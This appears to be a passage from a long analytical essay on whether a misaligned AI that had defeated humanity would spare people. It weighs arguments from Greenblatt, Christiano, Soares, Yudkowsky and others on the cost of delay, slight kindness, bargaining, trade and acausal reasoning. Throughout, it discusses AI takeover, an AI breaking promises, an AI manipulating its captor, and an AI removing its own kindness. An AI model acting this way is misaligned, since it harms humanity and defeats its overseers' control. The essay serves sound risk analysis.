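Yudkowsky's figure belongs to the second row. An AI that has just defeated humanity is still in the first row, where giving up Earth would mean giving up everything it has. *On Eating the Sun* notes that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years and that the next star is about 4.25 light-years away. Once the AI moves into space, it would still have only the solar system to use for more than four years, even if its probes travelled at the speed of light. Earth makes up only about 0.2 percent of the mass of the planets, but about half the mass of the four rocky ones.

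One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggested that Earth's share of the planets' mass is probably no larger than the share of Earth's land that people set aside as national parks. Another doubted that the comparison would hold after weighting land by economic productivity. People tend to put parks where land is worth little, whereas Earth would be the most valuable site an AI had.

In the LessWrong discussion, another commenter imagined an AI willing to pay one dollar for your survival. A dollar wouldn't buy air, food and a protected place to live, which are complicated and expensive to provide while the AI is taking Earth apart. Someone else argued that extra energy early on would let the AI send out more probes sooner and reach star systems before they moved out of range.

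The second point is correct, but the delay calculation already covers it. Sparing Earth may take away a large part of the resources the AI could gain in the first month, but if the only effect is to delay everything afterwards by a month, the AI still ends up with all but one part in 60 billion of what it would otherwise have had. Only an AI that is both patient and secure can treat the early sacrifice as a postponement.

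### Cases where the low price does not save people

An AI's impatience would affect how much it loses by delaying more than any error in the cosmology would. If it values everything 5 percent less for each year it has to wait, a month's delay loses it about 0.4 percent of the value it expects from the future, some 250 million times the loss from cosmic expansion. Greenblatt says that very weak motives to spare humans may fail if a month's delay loses the AI much more than one part in a million. An annual discount of only 0.0012 percent, far lower than any human investor's, is enough to reach that level.

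Greenblatt replies that impatient AIs are less likely to take over, because they have less to gain from benefits that arrive late and would be readier to accept a deal with humans. This works well against strong impatience, but mild impatience is harder to answer. An AI that discounted the future by 0.01 percent a year would hardly be put off by a takeover that took three years. Yet a month's delay would lose it one part in 120,000 of the future's value, far more than the fractions cited to argue that it would give up little by keeping humans alive.

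Some preferences have a similar effect even if the AI is patient. Christiano mentions an AI that wants to turn Earth in particular into a giant data centre. Distant galaxies wouldn't satisfy that preference, so the size of the universe doesn't reduce how much the AI would give up by keeping humans alive.

An AI with a rival can also lose a lot by delaying. Suppose two equal AIs have industries that double every month, and will eventually divide space in proportion to their size. If one pauses for a month to spare humanity and the other doesn't, the first ends up half as large as its rival. Its share falls from a half to a third, so it loses a sixth of everything. If both pause, each still gets half, and together they lose one part in 60 billion. Both would do better to agree on a pause, but each would have to trust the other to keep to it.

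Greenblatt limits this exception to AIs that can't coordinate, and to races in which sparing people would take a substantial fraction of any one AI's resources. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, the race is less of a danger to humanity, and how few resources it would take to spare people matters more to his own argument than he allows.

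An AI might also never get around to keeping humans alive, even if it slightly preferred to. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations almost never do a good job on extremely small priorities unrelated to the rest of their work, even when these would take little effort. Noticing the task, planning it and seeing it through can take more effort than the goal seems worth. He considers it plausible but unlikely that an AI would have this slight preference, understand that it did, and do nothing about it. An AI already directing the reconstruction of a planet would be better able than a human organisation to handle one more small task. But it would have to do so early, because people would not survive a long period of neglect.

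Greenblatt estimates a combined chance of around 20 percent that a small motive would fail for reasons like these. He lowers this to perhaps 15 percent to allow for AIs that want to keep humans alive strongly enough to override these reasons. He says both numbers are guesses, and he doesn't divide them among the separate causes.

### How strong a reason would have to be

An AI would spare humanity if *H* > *cV*, where *H* is the value it places on human survival, *V* is the value it places on all its long-run resources, and *c* is the share of *V* it would lose by sparing people. If sparing people would delay a patient AI without rivals by a month, *c* is about one in 60 billion.

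Even if *c* is small, a slight liking for humans may not be enough to save them, because *V* may be enormous. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes imagined an AI that loses one unit of value for each human it kills and gains 1,000 units from each star it uses. It would lose eight billion units by killing everyone. The commenter thought this AI might slow its industrial expansion to keep people alive, since eight billion units is more than the solar system is worth to it, though much less than the reachable universe is. But every second of delay puts at least 6,000 stars out of reach, so the AI would accept a delay of only about twenty minutes. If its probes travelled at only a tenth of the speed of light, it would lose fewer stars by waiting and would accept a delay of about two weeks.

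An AI that preferred living humans to dead ones only when everything else was equal would probably still kill them. Greenblatt's argument therefore needs an AI that will give up some share of what it could have, which is a stronger condition but still a weak one by human standards. Christiano compares a trillionth of humanity's resources to about $100 a year for the whole species, and says that most societies would spend far more than that on many goals, including respect for gods they are fairly sure don't exist. On the same scale, a month's delay would come to about $1,700 a year.

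If *H* is zero, the AI would not use any resources to keep humans alive. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argued that even a selfish AI might not bother to kill people, because they would fight back and the atoms in their bodies are worth very little. Another replied that sufficiently advanced nanotechnology would make killing almost effortless. The first commenter's argument also applies only to deliberate killing, not to deaths from waste heat, which the AI would have to use resources to prevent.

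*H* could also be negative. Christiano notes that with so few resources at stake, even a tiny preference would decide the outcome, including a preference that humans die. Keeping humans alive would take few enough resources that an AI could do it if it had some reason to, whether from its own preferences or a bargain with someone else, but that doesn't make the AI any more likely to have such a reason.

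## Whether a misaligned AI would care about humans a little

The simplest reason an AI could have for sparing people is that it cares about them a little, meaning that it prefers human survival just strongly enough to give up a tiny share of its resources. Christiano thinks there is a fair chance that even a misaligned AI would care this much. Soares and Yudkowsky think an AI is very unlikely to care in a way that would help anyone. In the comments on another of Soares's posts, Christiano and Soares debated whether AIs would come to value other minds without anyone working to make them do so.

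### The human example

Christiano used "kindness" to mean an agent's willingness to use some of its resources to help whatever weaker agents exist get what they want. He measured it by the share of resources the agent would use, and he was interested only in tiny shares, enough for a trivial effort but not for a real sacrifice.

Humans are the only highly capable minds anyone has observed, and Christiano thought it safe to say that they would collectively spend much more than a millionth of their resources on protecting the preferences of weaker beings. He gave no calculation, but a millionth of the world economy is a little over $100 million a year, and the ASPCA, an American animal charity, alone spends more than that. Christiano guesses that killing humanity would gain an AI at most a billionth of its resources. If so, an AI a thousand times less kind than humans would still spare them.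 Soares and Yudkowsky seemed to him about 90 percent confident that an AI would devote less than a trillionth of its resources to such kindness, a million times less than the human level, and he could not see what justified that confidence.

He also argued that untidy preferences make some kindness more likely. Suppose an AI's preferences consist of *N* separate pieces, and each has a probability *p* of being kind. If the pieces are independent, the chance that at least one is kind is

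1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If an AI's preferences have a trillion independent parts, each with a one-in-a-trillion chance of being kind, the chance that at least one is kind is about 63 percent. If the parts all have the same origin and are either all kind or all unkind, the chance is only one in a trillion. Christiano said that the less correlated the parts are, the more chances there are for kindness. Nobody knows how independent the parts would be, so the argument is a reason not to be confident that the chance is zero, but it can't establish what the chance is.

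His third reason was that training encourages kindness in AIs more directly than evolution did in humans. Developers reward AIs for treating people well, or at least for appearing to, and train them to imitate human writers, many of whom are kind.

### Objections to the human example

One objection is that nobody knows how to align an AI, so nobody could make it kind. Christiano replied that humans evolved some kindness without anyone intending it.

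Another objection is that Christiano is like the Texas sharpshooter, who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the bullet hole. Any species might examine its own quirks and decide they must be common. Christiano agreed that this would be a fair objection to predicting that AIs will love art because humans do, since only a species that loves art would think to ask. But he argued that every species that builds a powerful AI, kind or not, has reason to ask whether the AI will kill it, so humans are a fair sample of one. Soares paraphrased the argument as starting from a probability of about 50 percent, which the peculiarities of human history might reduce to 10 percent but not to 0.1 percent.

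Human kindness may be only a misfiring of instincts for looking after babies and relatives. Christiano replied that AI training could misfire in a similar way, because it selects for behaviour that people like. He thought that, if anything, humans had stronger incentives to be unkind than AIs in training do.

A more technical version of this objection is that the genome is far too small to specify a brain in detail, so evolution had to rely on crude rules, and kindness to strangers might be a result of their crudeness. Christiano pointed out that AI training also uses crude shortcuts, and he had seen no persuasive argument that evolution's shortcuts produce kindness but those in AI training do not. Humans can also tell relatives from strangers and the strong from the weak, yet they care a little about all of them.

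Others say that kindness must be rare among possible minds, perhaps as arbitrary as a desire to fill the universe with squiggles, and that one example can't outweigh this. Christiano considered this claim a guess about what evolution and training tend to produce, and gave it less weight than the one kind of mind anyone has observed.

He later addressed the objection that people may be kind because societies domesticated them and taught them moral norms, and that AIs will go through nothing comparable. He replied that people are also kind to creatures that never took part in human culture, so showing that AIs must lack kindness would require a much more detailed theory of minds and cultures.

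The objection Christiano found most compelling was that evolution shaped human motives while our ancestors were not very clever, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes smarter. If evolution had gone on selecting humans as they grew smarter, they would have learned to work out when kindness benefited them, and selection would eventually have removed kindness that didn't. Christiano doubted that continued training would remove an AI's kindness unless kindness was a disadvantage in the training tasks, but he agreed that an AI trained for long enough on cases where kindness was a serious liability would stop being kind.

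Whether a misaligned AI would care a little about humans depends partly on what its developers trained it to do. An assistant that has to please its users loses little by being kind to them, but a system trained to beat human opponents at business or war might lose a lot. If an AI cared about humans only enough to give them a trillionth of its resources, that preference would rarely affect its behaviour in training, so training would be unlikely to remove it. For the same reason, developers could hardly use training to instil it deliberately, and it would have to arise as a by-product of something else.

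Competition between AIs could also make them less kind after training. One commenter expected it to favour AIs that devoted no resources to humans, and thought a slight concern for humans was especially likely to disappear over many generations. Greenblatt replied that, outside an all-out race, a patient AI could care about humans and still do whatever it needed to keep its power.

### Kindness as a chain of accidents

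Yudkowsky doubts that AIs will be kind, mainly because he thinks humans became kind by an unusual route. *Human Values Are Contingent*, a page in the online supplement to his and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes that route.

Our ancestors lived in groups where they needed to predict one another, and their brains were much alike. They could therefore evolve a shortcut, which was to imagine another ape's thoughts by running their own brains in a sort of pretend mode. The pretending also produced real feeling, which is why people wince when they see someone drop a rock on their toe. An AI at the start of its training has no humanlike brain to use as a template, so it has to learn from scratch how people work, and it could learn to predict their pain perfectly without minding it.

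Yudkowsky and Soares think human concern for strangers arose partly from accidents of tribal life. Early humans were bad at calculating who was related to whom, so their feelings for relatives, friends and lovers blurred into a general goodwill. Aliens who were better at mathematics might have evolved separate instincts for individuals who shared 50 percent and 12.5 percent of their ancestry, and never felt anything for strangers. Culture later contributed too. According to the supplement, Christian universalism, the belief that one God made all people, played an important part in ending slavery. Yudkowsky and Soares would be saddened but not shocked if only 1 percent of alien species cared about outsiders, and they think kindness is much less likely in an AI than in an alien society.

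Human kindness helped people form alliances and so have more children, but Soares adds in *Niceness is unnatural* that other traits could have had the same effect. A reputation for honesty would also attract allies, and so would a mind that others could easily read.

Christiano drew the opposite lesson from Yudkowsky's list. If ten features of human life each made people a little kinder, then other species, and AIs, probably have some such features too. The combined effect of more independent influences tends to be closer to the average, so a longer list makes it less likely that humans are extreme in their kindness.

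Who is right depends on how the influences combine. Suppose there are ten of them and each independently has an even chance of occurring in a new kind of mind. The chance of kindness is 1 in 1,024 if it needs all ten, but 1,023 in 1,024 if any one of them is enough for a trace of it. Yudkowsky's account depends on something close to the first case, but the history he and Soares tell doesn't show that each step was necessary. Jains, for example, were taking care not to harm insects centuries before Christianity existed, so concern for outsiders developed in more than one way, although religion was involved there too.

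### How caring could go wrong

Soares relied on more than rarity in his reply to Christiano. He accepted that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying people's preferences in exactly the right way, people alive now would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. But he doubted that an AI that cared about humans in some sense would care in that way.

Soares would want the AI to act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, which Yudkowsky calls coherent extrapolated volition. Soares sees this as one narrow possibility among many, since an AI could as easily serve the wishes people state or the ones their behaviour reveals. An AI that granted every wish might leave only the most careful people alive and well. An AI trying to satisfy a baby's preferences would still face the question of whether to let the baby grow up.

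In the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares list seven ways an AI might care about "free people getting what they want" and still ruin their future. It might grant all wishes until somebody wishes for humanity's destruction. It might separate people so that they can't kill each other, after which most of them wreck their own minds with foolish wishes. It might build them a small world that indulges their spite as well as their love. It might hold them to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or bend their development to suit its own tastes. It might count all animals nearly equally and build a paradise for nematodes. Or it might move everyone into a simulation, where the first person to master the system becomes dictator until the stars burn out.

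Yudkowsky and Soares offer these seven scenarios as illustrations, not predictions. The scenarios make a good case that slight care need not lead to a wonderful future, but a weaker case that it leads to extinction, because biological humans are still alive in four of them. Some of those humans, though, might have changed so much that Greenblatt would count them as dead.

Christiano thought Soares was making ordinary decency sound harder than it is. He argued that most people who wanted to help a creature would stop if it objected strongly, and that they would not need a theory of its ideal wishes to know that it didn't want to die. He asked Soares to imagine a weaker species waiting for humans to arrive. One member hopes that the humans, who care a tiny bit about being nice, will leave the species alone with a trillionth of the universe. Another is sure that the humans will remake the species'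 society in a way that is as bad as murder. Christiano thought the second member was wrong about most humans.

Soares feared that people would agree to each step of an AI's help and end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start, like teenagers with the power to commit themselves permanently to a foolish philosophy. This worried him more than help that people would refuse. Vladimir Nesov, another participant in these debates, suggested that the simplest form of kindness would be strict non-interference, with some computing power set aside for humans to run their own affairs. An AI that did this would not need to interpret anyone's wishes, but it also would not stop people from destroying themselves.

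Soares said the exchange left him somewhat more inclined to think that a misaligned AI would keep existing humans and warp them in some direction it preferred. He put the chance of an AI having preferences about existing agents at at least 1 in 1,000. He was not sure he would put more than 90 percent on his own view.

### A better use for the same resources

Even an AI that really liked something humanlike might prefer a substitute. Soares said the obvious reason not to spend even a trillionth of your resources on something is that a similar option is better. He might pay $5 to give all the fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could turn them into wiser beings who understood friendship. In *But why would the AI kill us?* he applied this to humans: an AI that kept them for enjoyment would have to enjoy them more than any "puppets" it could make from their bodies.

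The argument applies to most reasons an AI might have for valuing people. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that an AI that wanted interesting minds to study could almost always use the same matter to build minds more interesting than ours. An AI that wanted to preserve its history might keep a digital record of how everyone's atoms had been arranged, and no longer need the people.

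An AI that wanted to preserve humans could also alter them to suit its other preferences. Yudkowsky and Soares note that even people who love nature might remove agonising parasites and child-killing mosquitoes from it if they could. Humans already alter their favourite animals. Charities that rescue cats and dogs also sterilise them, and breeders have spent centuries making dogs more obedient and better looking. An AI that kept all living humans fed but sterilised them would still end the species.

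One commenter noted an exception, which is that people with godlike power might redesign their animals or their culture, but most would not take their friends apart and rebuild them to be more pleasing. The commenter didn't expect an AI to care about people as friends, because human friendship developed under far more social pressure than AI training involves. Christiano's argument needs a similar distinction. An AI that wanted something like humans around could accept substitutes, but an AI that cared about what particular people want could not, if those people want to live.

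An AI might lose such a concern as it thinks about its own values. Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, expected the idea of "respecting existing weak agents" to stop making sense on reflection. He compared it with the concern that people once had for the gods in the sky. Their descendants lost that concern because they stopped thinking that the word referred to anything they should care about, not because they decided to be harsh to the gods. An AI might likewise conclude that its kindness never had much to do with the particular humans alive at the time.

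*niceness is unnatural* describes how an AI could remove its own kindness. An AI might be nice to a smiling person in front of its camera and feel nothing for people it can't see. A human who noticed this inconsistency in themselves would probably extend the kindness to everyone, but an AI might drop the kindness instead. *Maybe no matter what goal you train on, you get kindness out?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives four reasons to doubt that kindness is a general product of training, and self-modification is one of them.

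Christiano thought Habryka's claim was about what humans would do after long reflection, and he didn't believe they would give up 99 percent of their kindness to existing beings. Greenblatt also found it implausible that most humans would, on reflection, want to end the lives of people who wanted to keep living.

A commenter on Greenblatt's notes tested this with a thought experiment about a planet of conscious aliens whose conventional morality tells them to build a machine that will turn them all, including their children, into paperclips. The aliens would object strongly to any interference, but the commenter predicted that many humans would still demand violent intervention. The case shows that human respect for other agents has limits. But the humans would be intervening to keep the aliens' children alive, so it is weak evidence that beings who care slightly about a harmless species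 would kill it for its matter.

### Slight care and a slight share of resources

In 2025, a commenter on Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research called it a fallacy to infer from an AI's "slight caring" about humans that it would spend a slight percentage of its resources on them. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 percent of the fruit budget on apples. An AI could likewise prefer one more galaxy to a preserved Earth, even if it already had a billion galaxies.

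Greenblatt replied that he would call the attitude to apples a slight preference. He used "slight caring" to mean being willing to give up something like a billionth or a trillionth of your resources, even after learning that you are extremely rich and that such a small share could buy a great deal.

Under the earlier inequality, the AI would spare humans if *H* > *cV*, where *H* is the value it places on human survival, *V* is the value of its resources, and *c* is the share of that value it would lose by sparing them. In the commenter's version, *H* is a fixed amount, so *cV* exceeds it if the universe is large enough. In Greenblatt's version, *H* is a fixed share *s* of *V*, so the AI would spare humans if *s* > *c*, whatever the size of the universe.

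Another commenter illustrated the first attitude with a calculation. If matter could perform 10^35 operations per second per kilogram, and each human needed a hundred times their body weight to live in minimal comfort, then one second of one person's life would use up as much computation as all of today's computers could do in about 3 billion years. But the matter needed for eight billion people would be only about one part in 100 billion of the mass of Earth. The loss would therefore seem enormous to an AI that counted operations but negligible to one that considered what share of its resources it was giving up.

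Critics doubted that a superintelligence would judge a loss by its share of total resources rather than its absolute size. One called the idea "absolutely bonkers", arguing that humans think this way because they are insensitive to large numbers, which would cripple a more capable mind. Greenblatt answered that an advanced mind need not care only about the final arrangement of matter, or value each extra galaxy as much as the last. He thought even fairly utilitarian people would not kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. This is a good answer to the charge of incompetence, since a person can understand large numbers and still refuse to commit murder for money, but it doesn't show that training would give an AI the same scruple.

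A third critic thought the AI might want to give humans a small share, but also want to treat a vast number of other causes just as well. A delay that took galaxies away from all of them could then matter more to the AI than humanity's share. Greenblatt conceded some points during the discussion, and put the chance that an AI's own care would keep humans alive at about 35 percent.

### Disempowerment as the default

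Nesov thinks human survival is more likely than Greenblatt does. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, he argues that if developers soon build AIs that can advance technology without human help, humanity will probably survive comfortably but only ever have a tiny part of the universe. He thinks the main danger of extinction comes during the transition, before the AIs have an overwhelming advantage.

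His argument relies on a difference between neglect and exploitation. The species that humans now drive to extinction tend to be those that take a lot of resources to preserve. Farm animals suffer as a side effect of people getting something from them. A mature superintelligence would have no use for humans, so it would have no such reason to treat them badly. If it kept them at all, it could easily give them the best life possible with the resources it allotted to them.

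Sparing humans still requires the AI to want them alive. Nesov compares the regard needed to what humans would probably feel for a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Few people would let it die out if saving it took almost no resources and carried no risk. He thinks training on human writing, or half-successful attempts at alignment, could plausibly give AIs this much regard for people.

A commenter called the balance that leaves people alive but powerless very fragile, because the AIs would let humanity die out if they valued it a little less and share real power with it if they valued it a little more. The claim about sharing power is doubtful, because keeping people alive takes such a small share of an AI's resources. An AI could raise that share a thousandfold, from a billionth to a millionth, and humanity would still have almost no power.

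Nesov agreed that the argument doesn't work without this minimal alignment. He also admitted that a stingy superintelligence could let everyone now alive die and restart humanity later from genetic data and internet archives, with AIs playing the parts of humans for the first new generation. He would say this still preserves the future of humanity.

### An active wish to harm or alter people

Small preferences could also lead an AI to destroy humanity rather than save it. One of Greenblatt's commenters listed things an AI might want to do with Earth that would kill everyone, such as making it beautiful, saving its ecosystem, maximising obedience to the law, or filling it with rewarding work for a personal assistant. Greenblatt replied that an AI could do something destructive with Earth and still keep people alive elsewhere using few extra resources.

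That reply doesn't work if the AI's wish is about the people themselves, as with an AI that rewires every brain to adore it. Yudkowsky and Soares remark that an AI that picked up preferences at random from human writing would care about Hell roughly as much as Heaven. Greenblatt adds that an AI might harm people to carry out a threat against someone who cared about them, which could be worse than killing them.

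He still thinks an AI is unlikely to actively want to harm or alter people, and he puts the chance that such a wish would cause extinction after a takeover at about 4 percent. He sees little reason for anyone to want to harm a powerless group. He also expects that an AI with an odd fixation on humans would, on reflection, come to want something less specific than a particular state of the people now alive.

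This argument is also a problem for those who expect an AI to care slightly about humans, because reflection that weakens its fixation on present-day humans might also weaken its fondness for them, much as Habryka predicts. Greenblatt can answer that respect for the wishes of any existing intelligent being is a general principle, which might survive reflection even if a fixation on humans would not. But then the hope for survivors depends on the AI having that principle, since fondness for humans alone would not be enough.

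### The premise that decides the dispute

The dispute is mainly about whether training tends to give an AI a lasting concern for what existing people want, even when the AI could make something it likes better. If it does, even a billionth of the AI's resources would be enough for people to survive its expansion, provided that the AI is patient and secure. An AI without this concern might leave no survivors, even if it had many other humanlike drives.

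Humans are Christiano's only example of minds with such a concern, and he hasn't shown that a very different process would produce it again. Humans have also never had the power to redesign every other species without sacrificing anything themselves, so nobody knows how much of their kindness would remain if they did.

Yudkowsky and Soares have shown that slight care could take many forms and that most of those they describe are bad, but not how likely training is to produce each one. Another of Greenblatt's commenters pointed out that a space of possible minds doesn't come with probabilities, and that developers are trying to build something that resembles a human mind in at least some ways, rather than picking a mind at random. Those who disagreed replied that developers grow these systems by a process they don't fully understand, and can shape the outward behaviour without knowing what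 kind of mind produces it.

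## Whether bargains or trade would give an AI reason to spare humans

An AI that didn't care about people might still keep them alive if it got something in return. Humans could offer to stop fighting it or to work for it. Others, such as an alien civilisation, could offer it something in exchange for sparing them. Greenblatt thinks an AI would probably have some motive to keep humans alive, and guesses that about 60 percent of that motive would come from deals with others and 40 percent from the AI caring about people for their own sake.

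### Why a war leaves room for a settlement

War destroys things that both sides want. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states ever fight, since they could divide the prize according to the likely result and avoid the destruction.

Suppose humans and an AI are competing for resources worth 100 units. The AI would win a war 90 percent of the time, and each side would lose 5 units in the fighting. The AI can expect 0.9 × 100 − 5 = 85 units from a war, and humans can expect 0.1 × 100 − 5 = 5. If they agree that humans keep anything between 5 and 15 units, both do better than by fighting.

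Fearon gave three reasons why rational states might fight anyway. Each side may know things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and have a motive to bluff. One side may be unable to commit to keeping an agreement, or the prize may be impossible to divide. Matthew Barnett, who works at Mechanize, a startup that builds training environments for AIs, sees no good reason to expect any of these problems between humans and AIs. He therefore thinks an AI with different goals would be more likely to negotiate than to fight. If AI transforms the world this century, he puts the chance that misaligned AI directly causes human extinction at around 5 percent.

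A settlement that both sides prefer to war can still be terrible for humans. The AI would concede at most what humans could expect to win by fighting, plus what it would itself lose by fighting. In the example, this comes to 10 + 5 = 15 units. If the AI would win 99.9 percent of the time and lose only 0.01 units by fighting, the maximum falls to 0.11 units. Humans would also accept less than the maximum, because people who expect to die in a war will accept almost any terms.

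Barnett has suggested that people could still be well off with a share as small as 0.01 percent, but that depends on when they receive it. 0.01 percent of the Sun's output is about 220,000 times the sunlight that reaches Earth, while 0.01 percent of Earth's land is about the size of Northern Ireland. Even at the population density of Bangladesh, eight billion people would need about 4 percent of Earth's land just to live on, and farms now take up about a third of it. While humans are still strong enough to bargain, the AI probably has only Earth to share, so people would have to ask for much more than 0.01 percent.

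A superintelligence could still end up in a war through miscalculation. In hindsight, some deal would always have left both sides better off than the war did, but, as Anthony DiGiovanni notes in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, an agent has to choose its strategy while it is still uncertain. Suppose the AI in the example thinks there is a 90 percent chance that humans would accept 6 units and a 10 percent chance that they would fight for anything less than 14. If it offers 14, it keeps 86. If it offers 6, it keeps 94 when humans accept and expects 85 when they fight, an average of 93.1. The low offer is better for the AI on average, even though it carries a 10 percent chance of a war that the higher offer would have prevented. Humanity is also divided into about 200 states, and some might reject terms that others accepted.

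### Why a settlement might not last

Barnett's case is weakest on whether a deal would last, because the balance of power would keep shifting. Suppose humans settle for 10 units today. If the AI could defeat them a year later at almost no loss to itself, it would have no reason to let them keep more than a fraction of one unit. Humans who foresaw this might prefer to fight at once, while they still had a 10 percent chance of winning, and an AI that expected this might attack first. Humans could try to build a device that destroyed something valuable if the AI broke the agreement, but the device would have to keep working against an AI that grew more capable every month.

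In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider a deal with a young AI that people could still shut down. People let it grow into a superintelligence, and in return it promises to spend a large part of the universe on a future they would like. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to break the promise. They think people evolved a sense of honour because our ancestors dealt with the same neighbours again and again, and they doubt that training would produce the same instinct in an AI. A superintelligence would also have no punishment to fear. Some European colonists broke treaties with Native Americans once the tribes could no longer resist, although others mostly kept theirs.

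Even an AI that wanted to make an honest deal would have trouble doing so. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI whose makers have a reckless rival, a company two months away from building a different superintelligence that would destroy both humanity and the first AI. This gives the first AI a strong incentive to make a deal. But its makers can't distinguish an AI that will keep its word from one that won't, so they would release either, and the AI gains nothing by being trustworthy. A used-car buyer faces a similar problem when a dealer asks $8,000 for a car that is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. Buying makes sense only if the chance that the car works is above 80 percent, but a dealer who sees that the buyer can't tell the difference will bring out a broken one.

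In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Soares applies the same reasoning to an AI locked in a box. Its captor guesses that the AI has a 50 percent chance of handing over half the universe if released. That averages out to a quarter of the universe, which sounds better than what the next AI would offer. But the captor would release a traitor just as readily on those grounds. Soares argues that anyone who understood the AI's mind well enough to exclude traitors could probably build an AI that wanted to help. He also expects the AI to manipulate its captor long before the negotiations get this far.

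This is a good argument against relying on a promise of half the universe. In a comment under Soares's post, Greenblatt agreed that it holds for large shares, but said the real question is whether an AI would devote between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources to people. Even a faint preference for keeping promises might be enough to make an AI give up that little, so the outcome would again depend on what the AI cared about.

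### Trade with a more capable partner

Humans could also offer their labour. In *We Don't Trade With Ants*, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts challenged the claim that a superintelligence would no more trade with us than we trade with ants. She argued that ants could do useful things for us, such as cleaning narrow spaces, spying, or leaving our houses when asked. In her view, we don't trade with them mainly because we can't talk to them, a barrier an AI wouldn't face with us.

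Economists make a more general argument, called comparative advantage, that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose an AI needs a minute to design a chip or dig a ditch, while a human needs a year for the chip and an hour for the ditch. Each ditch the human digs gives the AI time to design another chip.

The AI gains from trading for human labour only if the labour is worth more to it than the resources that keep the labourer alive. If the land that feeds one labourer could power machines that do the work of fifty, the AI would do better to take the land. Comparative advantage implies that humans would have something to sell, but they might not earn enough to live on.

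In his reply to Grace, Soares says he expects a sufficiently capable AI to take people apart once it can turn their matter into a better trading partner, or into a drone that doesn't need to be paid. Being useful would then protect people no better than it protected working horses once tractors could replace them.

The arguments for and against trade protecting humans can both be right, but about different times. An AI that had just won might own few robots and need people to run its mines, power stations and chip factories. It would then have a reason to keep those workers alive for some years, until robots could replace them, but little reason to feed anyone else.

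### Aliens who might pay for humans

An AI that kept expanding might eventually meet another civilisation. If the aliens cared about species like ours, they could offer the AI resources useful for its own goals in exchange for any humans it had kept. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would keep brain scans of humans for such a trade. He also thinks humans with a well-aligned superintelligence might trade for the victims of another species' AI and give them a place to live.

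David Matolcsi estimates in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) that the nearest expanding civilisation is probably at least 100 million light-years away, since a closer one would probably have reached Earth already. At that distance, the AI and the other civilisation would take about 50 million years to meet, even if both expanded at nearly the speed of light.

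Suppose the AI thinks it has a chance *q* of meeting a buyer who would reward it for sparing people, giving it resources equal to a share *b* of its own long-run total. Suppose also that sparing them would again lose it a share *c* of that total, about one part in 60 billion for a month's delay. The AI gains on average by sparing them if *qb* > *c*. If *q* is 1 percent, the buyer must give more than one part in 600 million, or about 33 galaxies if the AI could otherwise have had all 20 billion within reach. If *q* is 50 percent, less than one galaxy would be enough.

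If aliens would offer as much for brain scans as for living people, the AI would have no reason to keep people alive. One of Soares's commenters pointed out that aliens who valued unbroken physical life might offer more for living people. The same commenter warned that aliens with frightening moral views could also influence what happened to us.

People disagree about whether someone restored from a scan has survived. Soares classifies such futures as afterlives and asks whether you would have survived if the aliens bought several copies of you, woke you billions of years later in a zoo, or altered your mind first. Greenblatt counts people as dead if their scans are never run, but he expects that anyone who had the scans and any motive to run them would run at least some. Another commenter thought many religious people would rather die than have an AI upload them and trade them to aliens.

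### Trade between agents who never meet

Some researchers think an AI could also trade with civilisations too far away for any message to reach. This idea, called acausal trade, grew out of a puzzle, the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Two prisoners in separate cells must each decide whether to inform on the other. Each serves two years if both stay silent and three if both inform. If only one informs, that prisoner serves one year and the other serves four. Informing shortens a prisoner's sentence by a year whatever the other does. In the standard analysis, both therefore inform and serve three years, although they would have served two if both had stayed silent.

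Now suppose the prisoners are two copies of the same computer program. Each can be sure the other will make the same choice, so the only possible results are two years each or three years each, and both do better to stay silent. Researchers at MIRI extended this to programs that are not identical. Their program FairBot reads its opponent's code and cooperates if and only if it can prove the opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages.

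An acausal trade has the same structure. Suppose an AI here wants paperclips, and a civilisation in some unreachable region wants species like ours to survive. Neither ever sees what the other does, so the civilisation makes paperclips if it predicts that the AI will spare humans, and the AI spares them if it predicts that the civilisation will make the paperclips.

Whether acausal trade is rational is controversial. In a related problem, you can see a box containing $1,000 and another containing $1 million. A reliable predictor filled the second box only because it expected you to leave the first one alone. As Wolfgang Schwarz explains in *On Functional Decision Theory*, the standard view is that you should take both, because you are then certain to get $1,000 more. But most people who reason this way find the second box empty, and Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that taking only the million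 is rational. An AI that took both boxes would see no point in acausal trade, since nothing it does can cause a distant civilisation to keep its side of the bargain. Training might not favour AIs that take only the million, because, as DiGiovanni points out, agents that reason acausally don't necessarily acquire more resources.

*Evidential cooperation in large worlds*, which Caspar Oesterheld set out under another name in 2017, is the idea that agents who reason alike can benefit each other without having to predict a particular partner. A large enough universe contains many agents who think about this question in much the same way. If you decide to use some of your resources on what others value, that is evidence that they will decide likewise, and that some of them will use resources on what you value. Suppose a hundred such agents each give up one unit to make something that another of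 them values at ten. If each agent also receives one of these things, each ends up nine units better off.

Greenblatt has given cooperation with agents elsewhere as the main decision-theoretic reason AIs might be slightly nice. But only agents with resources to contribute gain from such cooperation, and defeated humans would have none. So to spare us for this reason, an AI would have to believe that enough powerful agents elsewhere cared about creatures like us.

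### Simulations that reward mercy

Matolcsi proposes a more concrete way to reward an AI for sparing humans. If humanity in some world aligns its superintelligence and settles much of the universe, it could use a small part of its resources to simulate civilisations that are about to build powerful AI. The simulations would be convincing enough that an AI which had just taken over couldn't tell it was in one.

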